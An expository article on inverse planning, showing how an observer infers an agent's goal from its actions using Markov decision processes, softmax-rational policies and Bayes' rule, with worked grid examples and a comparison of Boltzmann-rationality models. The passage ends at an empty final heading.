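# Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour by inverse planning with softmax-rational policies

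## What does an observer need in order to read a goal from actions?

Inverse planning is a method for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The observer assumes that the agent chooses sensible actions for its goal. For each goal on a list, the observer works out how a sensible agent with that goal would behave and compares this with what the agent did. Goals that would make the observed actions sensible become more credible, and the others less so. Cognitive scientists use the method to model how people understand one another, and engineers use it to build machines that recognise what a person is trying to do. The agent and the observer can each be a person or a machine.

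*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts with a woman who is walking down a street when she pauses, turns and begins running the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go. She may have dropped a letter into a mailbox that the observer missed, and be hurrying to her next errand. Or she may just be behaving erratically on the way to the place she was already heading for. An earlier version of the scene, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005), adds that she might have seen someone she wants to avoid. Her movement fits all of these explanations and many others.

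Besides the actions themselves, the observer needs a model of how goals lead to actions in that setting and some idea of which goals people there tend to have. Baker and colleagues compare the problem with vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision has to work back from the image to the scene. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, and the observer has to work back from the actions to the goal.

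### A goal as a planning problem

The usual model of the actor's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the actor in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards the actor collects. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Baker and colleagues give golf as an example. The state comprises the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The transition probabilities express the uncertainty about where the ball will land, and each stroke has a reward of −1.

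A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the actor can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Each quantity defines the other:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

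V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. These are the Bellman equations for optimal behaviour, and a computer can solve them by starting from a guess at V and applying them repeatedly until the values stop changing. Conventions vary. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attach rewards to states alone and multiply future rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that a distant reward counts for less. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, compute the Q-value assuming that the actor will keep making occasional mistakes, which gives every route a slightly lower value than it would have for a perfect planner.

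The MDP represents a goal such as "reach this place at least cost" through its reward. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used in 2009, a move to a neighbouring square costs 1, a diagonal move costs √2, and standing still costs 1. The goal is a terminal state, where the costs stop, so the plan with the highest total reward is the shortest path to it. If standing still cost nothing, the best plan would be never to set out. To represent a different goal, the observer moves the terminal state and keeps the walls and possible moves the same.

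Suppose the woman is on a street with eleven positions, numbered from 0 in the west to 10 in the east. Her home is at 0, her office is at 10, and each step has a reward of −1. She is standing at position 4. If she is going to the office, a step east has a Q-value of −6 because it leaves five more steps, and a step west has a Q-value of −8 because it leaves seven.

| Her goal | Q-value of a step west | Q-value of a step east |
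|---|---|---|
| Office (position 10) | −8 | −6 |
| Home (position 0) | −4 | −6 |

A step west wastes two units of effort if she wants to go to the office and none if she wants to go home. Differences like this are the evidence about her goal. The total effort needed to reach each place matters less. Going home from position 4 takes less effort than going to the office, but that alone is no reason to think she is going home.

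### The principle of rationality

The table gives the value of each step, but not which step she will take. The observer needs an assumption that links behaviour to value to predict this. The usual assumption, called the principle of rationality, is that agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs about the world.

Daniel Dennett's work is the best-known philosophical source for the assumption that an agent is rational. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. In principle, the player could trace the electrical events inside the machine (the physical stance) or follow its program step by step (the design stance), but both are hopeless in practice with a good chess computer. The player does better to take the intentional stance, which means working out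 the best move given the rules and aims of chess and expecting the computer to make it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets this out as a procedure. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will further its goals in light of those beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed.

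Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent missed some information or weighed its goals differently, and only later doubt that it is rational. When the woman in the street turns, for example, an observer looks for a mailbox or a change of plan well before suspecting that she acts at random.

Dennett's procedure predicts an action from beliefs and desires. The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra gave the principle a form that can also infer a goal from an action, and that doesn't require beliefs and desires. In what they call the teleological stance, an observer relates an action to a future state of the world and to the physical constraints of the situation. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) states that a goal state explains an action if and only if the action appears to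 be the most justifiable way to reach that state within the constraints of reality. In the paper's example of a chicken crossing the road, "to get to the other side" explains the crossing by an outcome that would justify it, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a cause in the chicken's mind.

The proposal grew out of work with infants, beginning with *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). In that study, one-year-olds watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they looked longer at the same jump than at a new straight approach. Gergely reports in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that infants can fill in any one of three elements (action, goal, constraints) when they can see the other two. This very nearly describes inverse planning, in which an observer works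 back from the action and constraints to the goal, reversing a planner's step from goal and constraints to action.

The observer must also be able to reject a goal when the actions would be an inefficient way to reach it, or the efficiency principle would exclude nothing. Schachner and Carey (2013) make this point explicitly and raise dance and ritual as awkward cases. A dancer who crosses the floor and comes back has taken an inefficient route to any location, so an observer who considers only locations as goals will find none that fits.

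False beliefs cause a different difficulty. Suppose the woman is running to a shop that, unknown to her, has closed. Nothing in the street justifies the run, and Csibra and Gergely accept that a stance based on reality alone fails here. The observer can still assume she is rational by crediting her with a belief that the shop is open. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines a rational agent as one that acts optimally by its own internal model of the task, which may be wrong. This makes the search larger, since the observer must now infer beliefs and goals together, and a strange action may be due to either. Baker and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2009 mazes by assuming that the actor sees its whole surroundings, which makes their model a formal version of the teleological stance.

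### Weighing one goal against another

The observer still has to combine what the actor did with what was likely beforehand. Bayes' rule does this:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The prior is the probability of a goal before the observer sees the actions. The likelihood is the probability that an actor with that goal would behave this way. The observer multiplies the two for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1 across all goals. The result for each goal is its posterior, the probability the observer should give that goal after seeing the actions.

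For the woman at position 4, suppose the time of day and her walk so far give the office a probability of 0.8 and home 0.2. Suppose also that at each step she takes the better direction for her goal with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.1. Inverse planning computes these step probabilities from Q-values using a softmax policy, which makes actions with higher Q-values more likely. She then steps west, toward home. Multiplying the probability of that step under each goal by the goal's prior probability gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the office and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for home. Scaled to sum to 1, these values give home a probability of 0.69. A second step west raises it to 0.95.

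The calculation works because the observer allows for mistakes. If the observer assumed the walker was perfectly rational, one step east would rule out home and one step west would rule out the office. A walk with a step in each direction would then have probability zero under both goals, and Bayes' rule could not give a probability for either. In 2005, Baker and colleagues therefore adopted a soft version of the principle of rationality, in which agents can often only approximate the best plan and sometimes do something unexpected.

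The observer could also consider a longer list of goals. "Go home by way of the mailbox at position 6" explains a walk that goes east as far as 6 and then turns back, without assuming any mistakes. But an observer who can add stopping places freely can fit any path, and so learns nothing about what the actor will do tomorrow. The prior limits this overfitting. There are far more goals with a stopping place than without one, so each starts with only a small share of the probability and needs strong evidence from the actions to become likely. Baker and colleagues give the example of a journey home from work. One small detour is weak evidence of an errand, but if the person leaves the direct route at the same spot day after day, or passes through that spot from several different starting points, an errand becomes a much better explanation.

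Bayes' rule divides belief among the goals on the observer's list, and the shares add up to 1 even if the true goal is missing. If the list contains only home and the office, a posterior of 0.95 for home means that home does much better than the office, but home may still be a poor explanation of the actions.

### Related methods

Researchers in artificial intelligence had worked on the same problem for decades under the name of plan recognition. In the logical versions that Baker and colleagues cite, by Kautz and Allen among others, a program uses a hierarchy of goals and subtasks to check whether the observed behaviour is necessary or sufficient for a given goal. Later probabilistic versions gave graded answers, but their designers had to supply the probability of each action under each goal or estimate it from a large body of recorded behaviour. Inverse planning computes those probabilities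 from the task itself, so it can handle a new obstacle, such as an unfamiliar wall. It shares this advantage with inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Inferring a whole reward function is more ambiguous than inferring a goal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated the behaviour as optimal and found that a large set of reward functions would explain it, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They preferred rewards that made the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir represented the ambiguity as a probability distribution over reward functions, with a likelihood that rises exponentially with the Q-value of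 each observed action. The papers by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, from 2005 onwards, use a likelihood of the same form but offer the calculation as a theory of how human observers infer goals. They consider only goals of the kind people naturally attribute to one another, such as reaching an object or passing through one place on the way to another.

### What observers assume and how actors behave

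The two approaches also make different assumptions. Baker and colleagues use the softmax policy to describe how an observer thinks the actor behaves. They can test this by showing people a path and asking what the goal is, and the result would hold even if nobody actually chose paths according to that policy. They acknowledge that human action may be irrational in many situations, and suggest that the mind may use a rational actor as a first approximation, much as people's intuitive ideas about moving objects are simpler than real physics. Ramachandran and Amir make assumptions about the actor itself. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward and follows a policy that stays fixed over time. Only the expert's own choices can support those assumptions, however natural they may seem to an onlooker.

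Dennett's chess player predicts a computer's moves by adopting the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett regards adopting this stance as a pragmatic choice, but the predictions will still fail if the computer plays badly.

Practical uses tend to depend on one claim or the other. A delivery robot that should let pedestrians see which door it is heading for needs a correct account of what pedestrians assume about moving things. Its designers may produce the motion by any method, as long as the result fits those assumptions. A navigation program that learns the woman's destination from her first few steps needs a correct account of how she herself behaves. If she likes to start her walk to the office by going west round the park, the program will wrongly infer that she is going home, and the inference is still wrong when bystanders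 make it too.

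## How is the goal computed, step by step?

The observer can do most of the computation before the actor moves, by solving one Markov decision process for each goal on the list and turning each solution into a policy. After that, each action requires one look-up and one multiplication per goal.

1. For each goal g, assume a reward R_g and a prior probability b(g).
2. Solve each goal's MDP by value iteration. Start with V(s) = 0 for every state, then repeatedly replace the value of each non-terminal state, using the rule

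   V(s) ← the largest, over actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R_g(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

   until the values stop changing. The discount factor γ is 1 if distant rewards count in full.
3. Compute the Q-values Q_g(s, a) from the finished values, and from them the softmax policy

   π_g(a | s) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)), summed over the actions a′ available in s

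4. When the actor takes action a in state s, multiply each b(g) by π_g(a | s).
5. Divide each b(g) by the sum of them all, so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 4 for the next action.

The exponential in step 3 makes better actions more likely but keeps every action possible. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) calls this way of updating a belief the BST update, after Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum.

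Step 4 leaves out the probability that the action would lead to the state that followed. That probability cancels in step 5 if it is the same under every goal. It does not cancel if the observer's list also distinguishes actors by ability, as the framework of Lepers and colleagues allows, because a stumble is then evidence about the actor's ability.

Value iteration needs care when there is no discounting, because endless costs have no finite total. According to Lepers and colleagues, it still works if there is a terminal state and at least one policy is certain to reach it from every state. Any policy that might never reach it must also have a value that falls without limit. A cost on every move guarantees the last condition, so the mazes of Baker and colleagues qualify.

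The modeller chooses the prior over goals. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012), a thesis that sets out the formal details of the 2009 models, gives equal probability to every square not blocked by an obstacle. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives higher probability to goals that are easier to reach from the starting point, so the observer considers nearby goals more likely before seeing any action.

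### Two goals on a grid

In this example, the actor moves on a seven-by-seven grid with no obstacles, whose coordinates run from −3 to 3 in each direction. It starts in the middle, at (0, 0), and can move north, south, east or west, with a reward of −1 per move. Its goal is either A, at (2, 2), or B, at (2, −2). The observer gives each goal a prior probability of 0.5, applies no discount and sets β = 1.

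Value iteration for goal A starts with a value of 0 in every square. After one sweep through the grid, every square except A has the value −1. After two sweeps, the squares next to A still have −1 and all the others except A have −2. Correct values spread outward from A by one square per sweep, so the starting square reaches its final value of −4 on the fourth sweep. The farthest corner is ten moves away, so all values are final after the tenth sweep.

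A first move north or east leaves the agent three moves from A, so the Q-value is −4. A first move south or west leaves the agent five moves from A, so the Q-value is −6. For B, the Q-value is −4 for a first move south or east and −6 for a first move north or west.

| First move | Q-value if the goal is A | Probability | Q-value if the goal is B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | −4 | 0.440 | −6 | 0.060 |
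| East | −4 | 0.440 | −4 | 0.440 |
| South | −6 | 0.060 | −4 | 0.440 |
| West | −6 | 0.060 | −6 | 0.060 |

The probabilities come from step 3. For north under A, the softmax is e⁻⁴ / (2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁶) = 0.440.

Suppose the actor moves north. The observer multiplies the prior of 0.5 by the likelihood of that move, which is 0.440 under A and 0.060 under B. This gives 0.220 and 0.030, and normalising them gives A a probability of 0.881. A second move north has the same two likelihoods and raises the probability of A to 0.982. If the actor moves east instead, the likelihood is 0.440 under both goals, so the probability of A stays at 0.5, and a second move east doesn't change it.

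North-north and east-east both begin a shortest path to A, but east-east also begins a shortest path to B. An observer who checked only whether the actor was moving efficiently toward A would miss this difference. After east-east, only a third move, north or south, would distinguish the goals. A move north would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.881.

With β = 0.5, the observer expects more mistakes. A first move north has a probability of 0.366 under A and 0.134 under B, so the probability of A rises only to 0.731. The ratio of the two likelihoods is e^(2β), because the move wastes two units of cost if the goal is B and none if it is A. With β halved, the observer therefore needs two moves north to reach the 0.881 that one move gave before.

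The probability of a bad move also depends on how many good moves are available. After two moves north the actor is at (0, 2), level with A. Only a move east brings it closer to A, while a move east or south brings it closer to B. If it goes north again, its route becomes two units longer whichever goal it has, yet the probability of A rises slightly, from 0.982 to 0.989. This is because the two good moves under B take up more of the probability than the single good move under A, which leaves each bad move with a probability of 0.060 under B and 0.096 under A.

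All of these numbers depend on the reward from step 1, so a value of β means little unless the reward is also given. In the baseline method of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), the agent receives a reward only at the goal state, and a discount factor of 0.9 makes earlier arrival worth more. If the actor on the grid received a single reward of 1 on arrival, with the same discount, a first move north would lose only about 0.14 units if the goal were B, and with β = 1 it would raise the probability of A to just 0.535.

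### Which values enter the softmax

The grid example uses optimal Q-values. Lepers and colleagues define the BST update this way, following earlier work by Miura and Zilberstein. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum instead assumed that the actor goes on following the softmax policy after each action, mistakes included. Baker gives the equation that the values must satisfy:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

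With a softmax policy, the Bellman equation averages over the actor's possible actions, weighted by how likely the actor is to take each one, instead of taking the maximum. The policy and the values depend on each other, so value iteration has to update both until neither changes. Baker and colleagues defined the value of a state this way in 2005.

The two versions give different answers for the same β. Suppose an actor is on a long street with the goal in one direction, each step has a reward of −1, and β = 1. With optimal Q-values, a step toward the goal is worth 2 more than a step away from it, and the actor takes it with probability 0.881. In Baker's version, the actor expects to make mistakes, and so expects to take about 1.2 steps per unit of distance. A step toward the goal is then worth 2.4 more than a step away, and the actor takes it with probability 0.917. An observer with optimal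 Q-values would need β = 1.2 to get the same policy. The gap widens as β falls, and β = 0.5 in Baker's version corresponds to about 0.77 with optimal Q-values. Anyone who takes a fitted value of β from the 2009 paper and uses it in the BST update as Lepers and colleagues define it therefore assumes a less reliable actor than Baker and colleagues did.

The versions can also rank routes differently. On a path along a cliff edge, an actor who allows for its own missteps has much more reason to keep well away from the drop than one who expects to walk perfectly from the next step onward. Baker's values allow for missteps, so an observer using them would find a detour inland sensible without assuming that the actor had an errand there.

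### Hypotheses about more than one actor

The procedure stays the same when the hypotheses describe more than a destination. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) apply it to a small two-agent grid world that Ullman and colleagues designed in 2009, and draw the agents as a robot and a living cube of cheese in a kitchen. The cheese wants to sit on a pink tile or a green one. The robot may want one of those tiles or neither, and it also receives the cheese's reward multiplied by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3. A positive multiplier makes the robot helpful and a negative one makes it hostile. Each hypothesis combines the cheese's goal, the robot's goal and the multiplier, so there are 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 hypotheses.

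For each hypothesis, value iteration with a discount factor of 0.99 yields a softmax policy with β = 2. The cheese's policy is computed first, assuming that the robot moves at random, and then the robot's policy, assuming that the cheese follows its own computed policy. The observer starts with equal belief in all 30 hypotheses and updates its belief in each one after every action.

In one run, Chandra and colleagues made the robot helpful and let both characters follow their best policies. The simulated observer inferred that the cheese wanted pink and the robot wanted green, but remained unsure whether the robot was helpful. This was because the cheese had reached its tile without assistance, and a helpful robot behaves just like an indifferent one when no help is needed.

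### Predicting the next move

An observer who has a belief about the goal can also predict what the actor will do. The probability of the next action is its probability under each goal, weighted by the belief in that goal:

P(next action a | past actions) = Σ π_g(a | s) b(g), summed over the goals g

After the agent moves one step north on the grid, the observer gives goal A a probability of 0.881. It then predicts that the second move will be east with probability 0.440, north with 0.395, south with 0.105 and west with 0.060. East is more likely than north, even though the observer strongly favours A, because east makes progress toward either goal.

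To predict several moves, the observer must compute the probability of the whole sequence under each goal, then average across goals. Before the actor has moved, the probability that the first move is north is 0.25, and the probability that the first two moves are both north is 0.099. This is higher than 0.25 squared (0.0625) because the goal stays the same from one move to the next, so a first move north makes a second more likely.

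The actor's surroundings may change between the observation and the prediction. In Baker and colleagues' 2005 model, the observer keeps its belief about the goal from the old setting, solves each goal's MDP again in the new one and averages over the new policies.

### When the observer cannot see everything

Often an observer sees where the actor ends up but not what it tried to do. The likelihood of a goal is then the probability of the observed change of position, which Baker and colleagues obtained in 2007 by summing over every action that might have caused it:

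P(s′ | s, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π_g(a | s), summed over the actions a

In their mazes every action succeeded, so an observer could tell each action from the change of position. The sum matters when actions can fail. Suppose that 40% of moves on the grid fail and leave the actor where it was. An observer who sees the actor try to go north and fail raises the probability of A to 0.881, but one who sees only that the actor has not moved learns nothing about the goal, because staying put has a probability of 0.4 under either goal.

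Sometimes the observer is unsure of the position too. Lepers and colleagues point out that the observer then faces a hidden Markov model, a standard model in which an unseen state changes step by step and gives off signals that the observer can see. Estimating the present state from all the signals so far is called filtering. If O(o | a, s′) is the probability of signal o when action a leads to state s′, and the observer keeps a joint belief b(s, g) about position and goal, the update is

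b(s′, g) ∝ Σ O(o | a, s′) P(s′ | s, a) π_g(a | s) b(s, g), summed over the actions a and the previous states s

Summing the result over positions gives the belief about the goal. On the grid, suppose the light is poor and the observer mistakes a move north for one south, or the reverse, one time in five. The observer thinks that the first move was north. The belief in A rises to 0.728 instead of 0.881, and the observer now has four cases to keep track of:

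| Position and goal | Probability |
|---|---|
| North of the start, goal A | 0.705 |
| South of the start, goal B | 0.176 |
| North of the start, goal B | 0.095 |
| South of the start, goal A | 0.024 |

The observer has to track the two possible positions separately because the best moves from them soon differ. After another move north, for example, the actor would be at (0, 2) or back at (0, 0). If its goal is A, moving north again is wasteful from (0, 2) but sensible from (0, 0). If part of the grid is hidden from view and the actor disappears, the observer should treat that as evidence too, and put more weight on goals whose best routes run through the hidden part.

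The observer can also infer the actor's β. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) infer it together with the actor's preferences among several objects, and carry both beliefs over from one trial to the next. When a barrier makes an object unreachable, they remove it from the possible goals and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the grid, an action can inform the observer about β without favouring either goal. Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 1 (the actor is purposeful) or 0 (the actor moves at random). A first move east has a probability of 0.440 if β = 1 and 0.25 if β = 0. Seeing this move leaves the two goals equally likely but raises the probability that β = 1 from 0.5 to 0.638.

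### Goals that change

So far the actor has kept one goal throughout, and any move that does not suit that goal must be a mistake. Baker's second model lets the goal change. Before each action after the first, the actor redraws its goal with a small probability c (Baker writes it γ), and otherwise keeps the one it has. The observer adds one step to the procedure. Before multiplying by the likelihood of an action, it mixes its belief with the distribution from which the actor draws new goals:

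b(g) ← (1 − c) b(g) + c θ(g)

Here θ(g) is the probability that a fresh draw gives goal g, which may be the same as the old goal. In the 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues instead defined the parameter as the probability of switching to a different goal. With two equally likely goals, a value of 0.1 therefore produces twice as many changes of goal under the 2007 definition as under the later one.

Suppose the actor on the grid goes north twice and then south twice, ending where it began. The table gives the probability of A with β = 1, first for a fixed goal and then for c = 0.1, where a redraw is equally likely to pick either goal.

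| Move | Fixed goal, judged after each move | Changing goal, judged after each move | Changing goal, judged after the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.841 |
| North | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.787 |
| South | 0.923 | 0.738 | 0.344 |
| South | 0.618 | 0.252 | 0.252 |

An observer who assumes a fixed goal still favours A at the end, because they give the early moves full weight and treat the return as a series of mistakes, but one who allows for goal changes gives older moves less weight and concludes that the actor is now probably heading for B. If c is 1, the actor draws a new goal before every action, so only the latest move counts. Baker and colleagues used this case to represent the rule of thumb of guessing the goal from the direction of the last movement.

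The last column gives the estimate of the actor's goal at each move, based on the whole path. To compute it, the observer combines the forward pass through the actions with a backward pass, which starts from the end and finds how probable the later moves were given the goal at each earlier point. The backward pass lowers the probability that the actor was heading for A on its second move from 0.975 to 0.787, because the actor may already have changed its goal by then. If the goal were fixed, the probability of A given the whole path would be 0.618 at every move.

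### Subgoals

In Baker's third model (the second in the 2007 paper, which swaps the second and third), a detour can also be part of the plan, because a goal is a list of places to visit in order, ending with the final destination. With probability κ, the prior adds a stopping place chosen at random from all the squares. If it adds one, it adds another with probability κ, and so on, so long lists are rare. To find the likelihood of a path, the observer splits it where the actor first reaches each stopping place and calculates the probability of each segment using the policy for the next place on the list.

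The same four moves, north twice and south twice, can be tested against the hypothesis that the actor is going to B by way of (0, 2). Under this hypothesis, each move north has a probability of 0.711, because it is the only good move toward the stopping place, and each move south has a probability of 0.440. Together, these probabilities make the path about 88 times as likely as if the actor were going straight to A. But with κ = 0.1 and 49 squares to choose from, this particular stopping place starts out 490 times less probable than having none. After one such trip, going straight to A is still the better explanation, by more than five to one. If the actor makes the same moves on a second trip with the same goal, the factor of 88 applies twice, and the hypothesis with the stopping place becomes the better explanation by about sixteen to one.

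To infer where the actor will end up, the observer adds together the probabilities of all the lists that share a destination. Planning takes little computation, because every segment uses the policy for a single place, and solving 49 MDPs gives the policies needed for any list. The obstacle is the number of lists. With two possible destinations, there are 98 lists with one stopping place, 4,802 with two and more than 235,000 with three. Baker could check every hypothesis only because the mazes were small and the sets of goals restricted, and expected realistic settings to require approximations.

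## Why a softmax, and what does its parameter mean?

The procedure uses an exponential to turn Q-values into probabilities, and every figure in the grid example depends on that choice. Under a softmax, worse mistakes are rarer. An actor that took the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise picked at random would also favour better actions, but it would step off a cliff as often as it took a slightly longer path. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have derived the softmax from different assumptions, which also show where it is likely to fail.

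### Three derivations

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, that should stay true when the café starts selling juice. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses a slightly stronger version, in which the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference d between their Q-values, through one function ψ(d) for every pair. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third:

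ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If better actions are always more likely, only an exponential satisfies this equation, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, and the policy is a softmax. The argument needs at least three actions, because with two there is no third ratio to match and many other rules also meet the conditions.

Sensible actors can break Luce's condition. Pitis describes an actor that is unsure what its options are worth, so it imagines one possible value for each and takes the option with the highest. Option a is worth either 2 or 5, and option b either 0 or 4, with both values equally likely in each case. The actor picks a three times as often as b. When option c, which is certainly worth 3, is also available, the actor picks a only twice as often as b.

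Economists usually derive the softmax from errors in valuation, an approach that Daniel McFadden developed for predicting choices such as how people travel. The actor always takes the option with the highest valuation U(a), which is Q(a) plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). If each valuation is converted into a time, T(a) = exp(−βU(a)), the highest valuation has the shortest time. With Gumbel errors, T(a) has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm clock that rings at random at a constant rate of exp(βQ(a)). The probability that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

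The standard deviation of these errors is about 1.28/β. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 per step, the actor typically misjudges each option by a little more than one step. Pitis cites a 1977 result by Yellott that connects this derivation to Luce's. If there are three or more options and the errors are independent and identically distributed, Luce's condition holds only when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution.

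The third derivation uses entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is 0 when one action is certain and log n when n actions are equally likely. Suppose the policy maximises expected value plus entropy:

Σ π(a) Q(a) + H(π)/β

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires Q(a) − (log π(a))/β to be the same for every action. Then log π(a) equals βQ(a) plus a constant, so π(a) is again proportional to exp(βQ(a)).

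The entropy term has two interpretations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat it as the observer's ignorance. Their observer knows only how much reward the actor loses on average compared with a perfect chooser. Many policies have the same average loss, and choosing the one with the highest entropy adds no further assumptions. Pitis treats the term as the value the actor places on choosing an outcome instead of having it imposed. That derivation needs an extra axiom, which Pitis calls a strong assumption, linking the probability of an action to the value the actor would lose if the action were unavailable. Pitis offers it as a principle for designing agents, not as a description of people.

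An experimenter can check the Gumbel account against an actor's choices. The argument from ignorance is harder to refute because it doesn't depend on how the actor decides, but it holds only while the observer is ignorant. An observer who knows that the actor usually drifts to the left when it errs should use that knowledge, which a softmax leaves out.

### Three models under one name

Researchers call at least three models of sequential behaviour "Boltzmann-rational". Jeon and colleagues define the term over whole trajectories and mention the Q-value version in a footnote.

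The policy in the BST update is a **softmax over optimal Q-values**. The actor's present choice is noisy, but its Q-values are calculated as if all its later choices will be optimal.

**Maximum causal entropy.** The actor maximises reward plus entropy over the whole task, so the entropy of its later choices counts toward the value of the present one. The policy is exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where the values solve the soft Bellman equation:

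V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), summed over the actions a

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

The logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum, which exceeds the largest Q-value by at most (log n)/β when there are n actions. Adding an action always raises it. In the version Baker and colleagues use, V(s) is the average over the actor's choices, so adding a bad action lowers V(s).

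**Softmax over trajectories.** The probability of a whole path is proportional to exp(β × its total reward).

Brian Ziebart and co-workers introduced the trajectory model to inverse reinforcement learning, and later the causal one. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), the observer records averages from the actor's behaviour, such as the number of left turns per trip, and chooses the policy with the most entropy among those that would reproduce them. Solving this constrained problem also gives a reward weight for each feature. "Causal" means that each choice depends only on states the actor has already seen. The paper also proves that this policy has the best worst-case accuracy, measured by the log probability it gives to the actor's choices. The method remains in use, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement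 Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

The causal and trajectory models agree when each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting. The probability of a path is the product of exp(β(Q − V)) along it. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each Q contains the V of the next state, so the intermediate values cancel and only the total reward and the value of the starting state remain.

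The model with optimal Q-values gives different predictions even then, because it divides probability separately at each junction. With a very high β, the causal model gives each of the six shortest routes from the start to A on the earlier grid a probability of 1/6. At the same β, the model with optimal Q-values gives the two routes with only one turn a probability of 1/4 each and the other four 1/8 each. An actor who goes north-north-east-east chooses between two equally good moves only twice, since after the second move only east leads closer to A, whereas one who goes north-east-north-east does so three times.

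Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to this property. In their example, three equally good routes join two places, and two of them share a first road. The softmax over Q-values gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities change for the return journey. They tested this model and the trajectory model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 7,403 trips that were not used in training and a map with more than 300,000 road segments. The most likely route under the trajectory model covered 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the softmax over Q-values. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4%. These gains are small, and the study tested predictions of drivers' routes, not how onlookers think drivers choose them.

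The trajectory model has a worse problem when outcomes depend on chance. Ziebart and colleagues extended it in 2008 by multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of its chance events, on the assumption that chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show how this goes wrong with a risky shortcut. Suppose a safe road has a total reward of −2, and a shortcut is equally likely to succeed, with a reward of 0, or fail, with a reward of −100. With β = 1, the weights are exp(−2) = 0.135 for the safe road, 0.5 for a successful shortcut and almost nothing for a failed one. The model therefore gives a successful shortcut a probability of 0.79, although no actor could succeed more than half the time. Both models based on Q-values give the shortcut an expected reward of −50 and a probability below 10⁻²⁰. An observer using the trajectory model would not be surprised to see someone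 take the shortcut, and would misjudge what that person wants.

Maximum causal entropy has its own problem on the grid. With β = 1, choosing freely among four moves can add as much as log 4 = 1.39 in entropy to the value, while each move subtracts only 1. The best plan is then to wander forever, and the soft values grow without limit. The equation has a finite solution on this grid only if β is above about 1.3, whereas the BST update works at any β. A time limit or a discount factor below 1 also removes the problem.

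### What β measures

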